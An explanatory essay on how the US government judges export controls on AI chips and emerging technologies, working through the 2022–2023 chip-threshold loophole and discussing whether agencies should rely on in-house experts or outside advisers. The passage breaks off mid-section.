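# Technical Expertise in Government for Judging Emerging-Technology Controls: In-House Staff and Outside Advisers

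## Technology controls and who has to judge them

A technology control is a legal restriction that a government places, for security reasons, on exporting, selling, sharing or releasing a technology. Britain banned the export of textile machinery as early as the eighteenth century, and Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the ban (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The modern American system began in 1940 with controls on military equipment, and Congress made it a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949.

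Most of today's arguments concern dual-use items, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. A processor is harder to classify than a missile, because the same part can rank products for an online shop or train an AI model for an army. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. The State Department licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

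BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced computing chips come under entry 3A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends chiefly on its "total processing performance", which engineers calculate by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. A control threshold is the technical measurement above which a restriction applies. *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a PolicyRisk summary of the rules, gives the entry's thresholds as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600; the two lower ones apply in combination with a measure of how densely the chip packs its performance. The H200 is far above all of them,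 and an exporter needs a licence to send one to China.

Software can also come under control because of who is buying it. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, sold chip-design software to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS, this was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Cadence admitted to conduct that included 61 violations, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence, and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

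US law also treats it as an export when an American company passes controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS reviewed 1,320 licences for these "deemed exports" in 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

### How a licence works

A licence permits the export of a specific item to specific parties for a specific use. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the timetable for reviewing applications. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly. It then approves the application, returns it because no licence is needed, gives notice that it intends to deny it, or refers it to other departments with its own analysis. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends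 denial must cite the legal basis for it, and one that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection.

Each application must be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days. The wait can be longer because the clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, while officials check on the foreign recipient, and while they consult another government. Miller & Chevalier report that processing slowed in 2025 and the first half of 2026, a period of heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

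The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has announced in advance. Under a "presumption of denial," officials start out expecting to refuse the license, while under case-by-case review they start without that presumption. The H200 chip moved from the first policy to the second in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau for chips with a performance score under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

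The departments read applications for different things:

- **BIS** examines the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, and it issues or refuses the licence. The Reagan administration separated this work from Commerce's export-promotion arm in 1985.
- **Defense** concentrates on encryption and on items that BIS controls for national security or regional stability. The second reason covers advanced chips.
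- **Energy** concentrates on items that could help a country build nuclear weapons.
- **State** has the widest brief, from missile technology to crime control and sanctions. It also chairs the specialist groups in which departments discuss missile, nuclear, and chemical and biological cases.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review any application, and each may waive that right for categories it considers routine. If they disagree about a case, it moves up through a series of interagency committees, with the President as the final level.

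### From a threat to a rule

Officials have to decide that an item needs a licence before anyone can apply for one. In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, Congress directs the President to rely on the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence for this work. They advise on specific threats, and they review and approve the criteria for putting items on the control list.

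The threat behind entry 3A090 was that companies in China would use American computing power to build AI models with military value. The newest chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives cyber-espionage, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction as examples.

Officials have to turn a worry of that kind into a description that an exporter can check against a data sheet, and it is easy to get the description wrong. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered only chips that could move data in and out at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A chip rated at 590 fell outside the entry however fast it calculated. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that paragraph with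 simpler ones in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Once the departments have reviewed a draft, BIS publishes the rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Most American regulators must publish a proposal and hear objections before issuing a rule. Congress exempted export controls from that duty, so BIS could put the January 2026 change into force on the day it was published. BIS also uses "interim final" rules, which take effect immediately while the public comments. The remote-access rule, which is one of these, took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

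That rule deals with a gap in the earlier ones. A company based in China that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, or a linked group of them, will supply such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

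The drafting of this rule was unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's own security staff. (A 2026 executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) Neither the Treasury nor the Council is among the bodies that Congress named for this work, although the law allows for other agencies "as appropriate". The statutory procedure is therefore an imperfect guide to who decides the technical content of a rule.

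Entries can also be removed from the list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced AI models, the numbers set during training. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry.

### "Emerging and foundational" technologies

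The chip controls addressed a danger that officials had already identified, but Congress also wanted someone to look for future ones. In section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, it told the President to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by existing lists of critical technologies. The section does not further define "emerging" or "foundational," so the officials who run the process have to define them.

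Congress was more specific about the evidence officials must use. The officials must draw on public information, classified intelligence, the government's reviews of foreign investments, and advice from BIS's advisory committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment, even though export controls are generally exempt from that requirement.

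When the process identifies a technology, Commerce sets the level of control. With some exceptions, it must at least require a licence for countries under an American embargo. This includes China, which is under an arms embargo. The State Department must then propose the item to the relevant multilateral regimes, the groups of countries that keep common control lists. If a regime has not adopted the item after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether security concerns justify the United States keeping the control on its own.

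BIS was slow to start. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 broad fields, ranging from biotechnology and artificial intelligence to logistics technology and brain-computer interfaces (I-Connect007, *U.S. Commerce Department Seeks Public Comment on Export Restrictions for Emerging Technologies*, 2018). It received more than 200 responses, according to FreightWaves' *Exporters' input 'valuable' to BIS*. A second call for comments, on foundational technologies, followed in August 2020. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised Commerce for taking no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*.

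Part of the difficulty is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot control a whole field. "Quantum information and sensing" covers university lectures as well as refrigeration equipment, so a usable control entry has to specify particular machines at particular levels of performance. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) listed items that included some from two of the 14 fields, quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

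At the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Emerging Technology Division does this narrowing. According to the bureau's *Office of Technology Evaluation (OTE)*, the division assesses how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, where its supply chain runs, and whether foreign buyers can get it elsewhere. Its staff use intelligence from all sources and global trade data, and work with subject specialists. One neighbouring division studies how controls affect American exporters' sales and market share, and another investigates claims that a controlled item is freely on sale abroad.

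### Two questions about every control

The same Act sets a general test for export controls. Its policy statement, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, permits them "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary for security or foreign policy. Officials therefore have to assess how any proposed control would affect the economy and how far security or foreign policy requires it.

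One is its security value, meaning the harm it prevents compared with what would have happened without it. Controlling even a dangerous technology prevents little harm if the restricted party can get an equivalent item from a source the control does not reach, a condition known as foreign availability. BIS's test is whether a foreign item of comparable quality is available in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective.

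The other is the cost. Exporters lose sales, sometimes may lose customers for good, and have less money for research as a result. Licence applications take time, and foreign competitors can make the sales instead. Congress treated some of this as a security matter because it regarded American leadership in science and manufacturing as part of national security. It ordered a continuing evaluation of how controls affect that leadership.

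In the January 2026 decision on the H200 chip, officials had to judge what chips of that class would add to China's capabilities, and whether making them for China would use up factory capacity that American customers needed. They responded by setting conditions on exports. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, the exporter must certify that American orders will not be delayed, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The only estimates in the notice are for paperwork, at 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of form-filling. It contains no estimate of the sales at stake or of the computing power China would gain.

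Lawyers can advise on whether the statute allows such a rule and whether its wording leaves a gap, and diplomats can judge whether allies will adopt something similar. Both are indispensable, but their training does not equip them to answer the engineering questions. These include whether buyers could make up for slower connections between chips by buying more chips (the weak point of the 2022 threshold), whether a rival's chip is of "comparable quality", and how much an AI developer could do with 760 H200s. Judging a rule's costs requires people who know how the industry makes and sells its products.

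Governments get this knowledge from two sources, in-house staff and outside advisers. In-house staff are scientists and engineers whom the government employs, including those on fixed terms or on loan. For example, Patrick McCartney, director of BIS's AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division, is the contact for technical information on the remote-access rule. Outside advisers are experts or bodies that the government consults but does not direct from day to day. One such body is the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, through which the Emerging Technology Division hears from industry.

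Britain concentrates licensing in the Export Control Joint Unit within the Department for Business and Trade, which takes advice from the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. In the European Union, the European Commission updates a common list of dual-use items, but each member state decides on licences itself and has to find the technical reviewers it needs.

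## Breaking the judgement into answerable questions

Nobody can answer "is this control good for security?" directly from evidence, so officials get further if they split it into smaller questions, each of which an identifiable group of people can answer. An engineer can measure how much slower a computing cluster runs on weaker chips but cannot tell whether an army wants the cluster, while an intelligence analyst may know the army's plans but not which chips they require. Six smaller questions cover most of the security side.

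| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who mostly holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What harmful use do officials fear? | Military plans, purchasing records, observed use | Intelligence analysts |
| How much does the item contribute to that use? | Tests of the same task with and without the item | Engineers in government laboratories and industry |
| What would the restricted party do without it? | Quality and output of rival products, stockpiles, smuggling, rented access | Intelligence analysts, economists, companies |
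| Does the control threshold separate harmful items from harmless ones? | Specifications of current products, and of products a maker could easily build | Engineers, mostly in companies |
| How soon will technical progress make the threshold obsolete? | Product plans, performance trends | Companies, engineers and economists who track the industry |
| Can officials enforce the control? | Shipping records, audits, site visits | Enforcement officers, exporters, intelligence analysts |

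The order of the questions matters because a clear answer to an early one can make later ones unnecessary. If a chip adds nothing to the weapon that officials fear, they have no reason to study how smugglers move the chip. Putting a monetary value on the answers is a separate task.

### The feared use and the item's part in it

Engineers can test an item only against a use that someone has described, and "military modernisation" is too vague for that. In its October 2022 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described more specific uses: faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for radar and jamming, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. These need very different amounts of computing power. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes a supercomputer, while a jammer in the field may run on a modest chip.

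This difference came up in the public comments on the rule. One commenter cited research suggesting that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that this might be true of certain weapons, but that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. The two positions are compatible, and neither establishes how much the advanced chips contribute. To find that out, someone would have to run the same design calculation on the restricted chip and on the best chip available without a licence, then compare the time and money each run takes. The published reply contains no such comparison, though officials may have a classified one.

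Intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about military use, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rule, is part of the Commerce Department. Congress has tried to bridge that gap through a federal law, published on GovInfo, that provides for intelligence officers to work on loan at BIS. The law makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that these officers know subjects such as illicit procurement, supply-chain weaknesses and emerging technology.

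### What the restricted party would do without the item

BIS's test of foreign availability has two parts, comparable quality and sufficient quantity, and different experts can judge each. Engineers can compare a Chinese AI chip with an American one, including whether the buyer's existing software runs on the Chinese chip. They are less able to judge how many working chips a Chinese factory makes each month, but economists and intelligence analysts can estimate that from equipment purchases and trade data.

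The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses a looser version of the test for certain supercomputer and chip-making uses. It reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made item outside the control "performs the same function" as the American one. That clause sets no condition on quality or quantity, so a poor substitute in short supply could satisfy it.

A control can itself change foreign availability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had aimed the 2022 rule at "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China did not make. When a commenter objected that the rule had given China's own materials suppliers a significant boost, BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gap and asked the public for specific information about what they could make. An assessment of foreign availability therefore needs a date and has to be repeated.

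A buyer can also stock up before a control begins. Companies asked BIS for longer notice of new rules so that they could prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Suppliers see this first, in their order books.

Smuggling and remote access are harder to measure. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One of his examples is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese firms, which was generally legal at the time. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. An audit by Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia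 later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The overall estimate comes from one analyst and depends on transactions that the parties have reason to hide, but even a much lower figure would matter to anyone judging the control.

Sales figures can mislead too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first H200s arrived only in August, after China approved deliveries under its own import licences. Most of each Chinese buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China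 by November. That month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia was no longer shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, after licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the third quarter.

James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over the Chinese market, but the Chinese government was also restricting imports. The low sales of American chips partly reflect those restrictions, so they cannot by themselves show that Chinese chips had become good enough to replace American ones. An economist with only these sales figures might miss this. If Grunewald is even roughly right about smuggling and renting, many Chinese developers still prefer the American chips.

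### Where the line falls, how long it lasts and whether it holds

A control threshold can fail by catching harmless products or by missing harmful ones. Officials can check for the first failure by reviewing the products on sale near the threshold. The second is harder to rule out, because a company can design a new product after reading the rule. Officials need to know which features an engineer could cheaply change, and the people who know that best work for the companies being regulated.

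Thresholds also become outdated as ordinary consumer products get faster and cross lines that officials drew for supercomputers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the chip thresholds in 2023, it exempted chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. It said it did this to keep the new limits from catching more of these products over time. The restricted country's own products may also reach the threshold, and better software may get the same result from weaker chips.

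Whether a fixed threshold is out of date depends partly on what the government wants. American policy was once to stay a couple of generations ahead, which meant raising the threshold as technology advanced. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Advisor, announced a different aim, "as large a lead as possible". Under that policy, officials intend the threshold to stay fixed while American chips improve. Engineers can forecast when a threshold will start to restrict particular products, but the choice between the two aims is for ministers and presidents to make.

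Enforcement is easiest when the exporter can find the answer on a data sheet. The 2022 rule required exporters to use the highest performance the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so two honest companies looking at the same chip should have reached the same result. Finding out where a chip goes after export takes more work. As an example of indirect evidence, Grunewald cites a Bangkok firm that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. An official who knew both the servers' power consumption and Thailand's capacity could have noticed that something was odd without a secret source.

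### How the list compares with section 1758

Section 1758, now in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, contains a shorter list. It requires that a technology be essential to national security, which corresponds loosely to the question about the feared use. It also lists three factors. The first, foreign development of the technology, matches the question about substitutes, and the second, a control's effect on American development, belongs with the drawbacks. The third, how well a control would limit the technology's spread, has to cover smuggling, evasion by redesign, and enforcement.

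Congress did not separately require officials to estimate how much an item contributes to a particular harm, where the threshold should fall, or when it will become obsolete. The omission makes some sense because section 1758 covers identifying technologies before anyone drafts a control entry. But it leaves a gap at the drafting stage, where the chip rule went wrong.

The information sources in section 1758 fit the six questions better. Classified intelligence helps officials assess the feared use. Reviews of foreign investments can show which technologies a rival is trying to buy, and BIS's advisory committees give officials access to engineers in industry. The comment period lets a competitor or an independent engineer point out a loophole.

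None of this bound the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it issued the 2022 chip rule. BIS said it would not use the section 1758 procedure for the chip-making equipment in the rule, because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It released the whole rule as an interim final rule on 7 October 2022, before taking any public comments.

### A worked case: the AI-chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

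The first version of entry 3A090 scored chips with the same basic formula as today's. It multiplied trillions of operations per second by bits per operation and added up the results over the whole chip. The control threshold was 4,800, which BIS explained a chip could reach with, for example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a maker from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

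Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020 and widely used to train AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, so the score is the same. Makers often quote a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, so BIS told exporters to use the ordinary "dense" figure.

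The A100 also met the entry's other condition, a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, because it was rated at exactly 600. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so a slow connection leaves some chips idle.

Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections. The A800 was an A100 with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Both kept their full speed at the 16-bit arithmetic used in training.

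| Chip | Score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Covered by 3A090 from October 2022? | Covered from November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800's score was more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia could still sell it to China without a licence under this entry.

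A simple calculation shows why the slower connection was a weak restriction. Suppose a training job takes 100 hours on A100s, with the chips calculating for 80 hours and waiting for data from each other for 20. (This split is invented, and real ones vary with the model and the cluster.) On A800s the waiting takes one and a half times as long, so the job takes 80 + 30 = 110 hours. A buyer could make up most of the difference by buying about 10% more chips. On H800s the waiting also takes 30 hours, but the calculating takes only about 25, so the job takes about 55. The H800, which Nvidia could sell freely, would finish in little more than half the time of the A100, which needed a licence. Engineers can also reduce the waiting by having chips calculate while data is on its way.

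A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside the entry offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It rewrote the entry in October 2023, and the new version took effect on 17 November. The new text omits the connection-speed condition, and the National Law Review also describes the condition as removed, although one of the bureau's replies to commenters suggests that it remained.

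Removing that condition was enough to catch the A800 and H800, since both score above 4,800. BIS added a new measure, performance density, to block a different way round the rule. A buyer could have bought a larger number of smaller chips, each below the threshold, that together matched a restricted one. Performance density is a chip's score divided by the area of its advanced silicon in square millimetres. The revised entry has two tiers:

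- **The higher tier** covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- **The lower tier** covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A100, for example, has a score of 4,992 and about 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. If a maker cut the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, which would put it in the higher tier. To keep a chip with a score of 2,400 out of the entry altogether, the maker would have to spread it over more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice the area of an A100 for half the performance. Makers could avoid the 2022 rule by turning down one setting, but after 2023 they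 usually had to make a worse chip to avoid the controls.

The revised entry still left room for Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 line, and had a density below 3.2. The H20 also had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models, but BIS had designed both versions of the entry around training.

### Which answer was wrong, and who could have corrected it

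BIS had described the feared uses in some detail, and the chips it singled out plainly mattered for AI, but it chose the wrong threshold. The 2022 entry separated the chips then on sale quite well, but not the chips that Nvidia could readily make. Two engineering facts would have exposed the problem: a maker can lower a chip's connection speed without lowering its calculating speed, and the slower connection is a relatively small handicap for a determined buyer.

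Nvidia's engineers certainly knew the first. Anyone who ran large training jobs had a good idea of the second, and so did specialists inside government, since the Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers. It is unclear from the public record whether anyone asked these people the right question.

BIS says it consulted its technical advisory committees before issuing the 2022 rule. It has not published what it asked them or what they answered, so an outsider cannot tell whether the advisers missed the loophole, kept quiet about it, or warned officials who went ahead anyway. Company engineers had the most relevant knowledge, but they worked for firms that would profit from a gap in the rule. This conflict of interest is a reason for the government to have someone on its side who can ask them detailed questions and recognise an incomplete answer.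 The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, 2021) had reported a year before the rule that the agencies protecting American technology suffered from "a dearth of technical talent".

The rule showed other signs of haste. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) had received more than 100 written questions by the time it held a public briefing six days after releasing the rule. Commenters pointed out that BIS had based the score on "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS then worked with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on a new technical note. They considered writing a guide to the old formula but decided to simplify the formula instead. The committees could evidently do useful work on the details when BIS gave them time.

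The fullest defence of the first rule comes from BIS. Its officials argued that the threat was urgent and that a long consultation would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, so it was better to issue an imperfect rule quickly. They issued it in interim form because they expected unintended effects, and they asked whether a "broader or different scope of control" was needed for the chips.

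The connection-speed condition also had a sensible purpose, which was to spare fast chips not built for large clusters, such as those in gaming computers. After dropping it, BIS protected that trade in other ways, including the exemption for chips outside data centres and a new licence exception. The exception let exporters send certain less worrying chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review the plan with other agencies.

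These are good reasons for acting quickly in October 2022, but they do less to explain why the correction took so long. Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, within weeks of the rule, so officials could tell from public information that the threshold had a gap. The original chip entry took effect on 21 October 2022 and stayed in force for almost 13 months. BIS had to review 43 sets of comments on 78 topics, and it was revising much more than one condition. But it could have dealt with the connection speed separately within weeks, because it had the power to issue rules without prior comment.

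Officials could have found the problem fairly cheaply before publication by giving the draft to a few chip designers with no stake in the sales and asking them to design the most useful product that would escape it. AI engineers could then have estimated how much a buyer would lose by using that product. This would have tested the threshold against what a maker could build next, as well as against what was already on sale.

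### The rule today

What China can buy no longer depends only on the 2022 and 2023 thresholds. Entry 3A090 still uses total score and performance density to determine which chips need a licence. But since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for China case by case for chips of the H200's class or below. The November 2026 remote-access rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Morrison Foerster reports that BIS sees a risk of diversion.

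The January 2026 conditions would make it hard to repeat the A800. Because they tie a product's Chinese shipments to its American ones, a chip sold only in China cannot qualify for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants to report the chip's connection speed, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and to explain any change in its specifications since launch.

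## Deciding which expertise to employ and which to bring in

A government has to arrange for technical expertise before a question like the one about connection speeds comes up, because hiring an engineer can take longer than drafting a rule. It cannot employ a specialist in every technology it may restrict, and the outsiders who know a product best often earn their living from it.

Most of the theory about this choice comes from studies of companies and legislatures, so applying it to technology controls takes some care.

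### Why an agency needs experts of its own to use anyone else's

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title phrase to mean an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they understood what the programming concepts were for.

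Officials need some technical background to question an outside adviser. Suppose a chip designer tells them that a slower connection makes little difference to training. An official who has run training jobs will ask how many chips the designer has in mind and how much of the data transfer happens while the chips are calculating, but one without that background can only accept the answer. Choosing advisers is just as hard without it, because an official who cannot follow a dispute between two consultants has to pick one by reputation or price.

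Hiring people who have the missing knowledge helps less than one might expect. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that new recruits or consultants could quickly supply knowledge that must fit with the rest of an organisation's work, because much of it concerns the organisation's own routines and needs, which people learn only on the job. They cite research that found companies took a considerable time to integrate new technical staff. A brilliant chip architect arriving at BIS would not know how exporters read a control entry, or what evidence the Defense Department finds persuasive.

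One good recruit is not enough either. Many organisations rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal add that a single gatekeeper works badly when a technology is changing fast and nobody knows where the next useful information will come from. An agency whose only AI specialist follows hardware could miss a software change that lets developers do more with weaker chips.

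An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, a condition called "lockout". Its staff know too little to notice that the field has become important, so they see no reason to hire, and catching up costs more each year. This is an argument for employing a few people in fields that the government does not yet control.

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, and their statistical tests concern research spending. The problem could well be worse in government, because a company that misjudges outside knowledge usually loses sales, while an agency that does so may never find out. The evidence from government is more anecdotal. Virdee (2025) argues in *Science, not 'Sir Humphrey'*, a primer for the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, that a lack of scientific knowledge in Whitehall makes civil servants depend on outside advice and leaves them poorly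 equipped to assess it.

Virdee's main example is from the Covid-19 pandemic, when a team whose job was to challenge official thinking found that testing very large numbers of people with a mediocre test was more useful than testing a few with an excellent one. James Phillips, a former science adviser to the Prime Minister, recalls that it took four or five months to get the system to recognise this. His account is one participant's recollection, and he thinks his side should have won the argument sooner. Virdee also argues, in a point relevant to lockout, that when departments contract work out, their own staff lose the chance to learn by doing it and become less able to supervise the next contractor.

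### Work that is hard to buy under contract

An agency that needs some in-house experts must still decide which jobs to give them. Transaction cost economics, associated with the economist Oliver Williamson, compares ways of organising work by what can go wrong between the parties. Buying a service works well when the buyer can describe what it wants, check what it received and change supplier if it is unhappy, but some government work meets none of these conditions.

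Employing experts makes more sense when the work is frequent, because the cost of training them is spread over many cases. A licence reviewer has to learn the control list, the review procedure and the classified computer systems, and that training is worthwhile for someone who will handle hundreds of applications. Secrecy is another reason to employ reviewers. An application reveals an exporter's customers and sometimes its product plans, and reviewers add intelligence about the foreign buyer. A consultant who had seen this information could be working for the exporter's competitor a month later.

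Other work is hard to specify. "Find any loophole in this threshold" is a poor contract, because the contractor could write a competent report that misses the A800 and still fulfill the contract. "Run this training job on an A100 at full connection speed and again at 400 gigabytes a second, and report both times" is much easier to contract out. An agency can contract out more of its work once someone on its staff has turned a vague worry into specific tests.

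Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, applied this approach to what he called sovereign transactions, of which foreign affairs is his main example. These carry the added risk of a lack of "probity", meaning the "loyalty and rectitude" with which people do the work. In a passage quoted by the management scholar Joseph Mahoney, he argued that strong market incentives put "the fidelity of the system at risk". A contractor paid for each completed licence review would have a reason to hurry, while a salaried official with a secure job would gain little from a quick approval. Williamson accepted that such a bureaucracy would cost more to run but thought the extra cost mattered little.

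Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that Williamson's account of public organisations is underdeveloped and draws mostly on sovereign administration, which makes it a poor guide to services such as water supply. The objection does little to weaken the case for employing licence reviewers, because deciding what a foreign army's suppliers may buy is close to foreign affairs. It matters more for forecasting and economic modelling, which involve no sovereign power and which governments can often buy like any other research. Williamson's argument is also about loyalty, which does not ensure that an official understands chips.

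### Why officials would bother to become experts

If the government hires an engineer for her knowledge of one generation of chips, she will be out of date within a few years unless she keeps learning. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked what would make an official keep learning. Their mathematical model has two kinds of official: zealots, who care what policy the government adopts, and slackers, who do not. Both can put effort into gaining expertise that is useful mainly in their present job, and the legislature decides how much discretion to give them.

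Discretion is a reward only for officials who care about policy, or "zealots". A zealot who will make the decision has a reason to study the subject, because better knowledge gets her closer to the outcome she wants. A "slacker", who doesn't care about policy, has no such reason. The benefit of studying takes years to arrive, so the zealot also needs to expect to keep her job. Gailmard and Patty therefore list secure tenure and control over policy among the conditions that support an expert bureaucracy. In an earlier version of the work (2004), they noted that job protection has this effect only under specific conditions, which concern the kind of expertise and the discretion that goes with it.

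If they are right, an agency that employs engineers only to comment on other people's drafts will end up with less knowledgeable engineers. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed, may be an example of discretion moving away from the specialists. One such rule will hardly change anyone's career plans, but routinely drafting rules outside the agency might.

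The drawback of this arrangement is that the officials who become experts are the ones with strong views. In Gailmard and Patty's model, "neutral competence" is inconsistent with officials' incentives. Someone who has spent ten years on chip controls probably has firm opinions about whether they work.

The model is least convincing when an official's expertise is also valuable to companies. In a related model, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether the private sector values what their staff have learned. Companies value knowledge of chips and AI models, so tenure and discretion are unlikely to keep these specialists in government without adequate pay.

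### How much an interested adviser can credibly say

Even an agency with good staff will sometimes have to ask people with a stake in the answer. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey. In their model, the decision-maker knows about the adviser's interest but cannot check what the adviser says. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk" because a false statement carries no penalty in itself.

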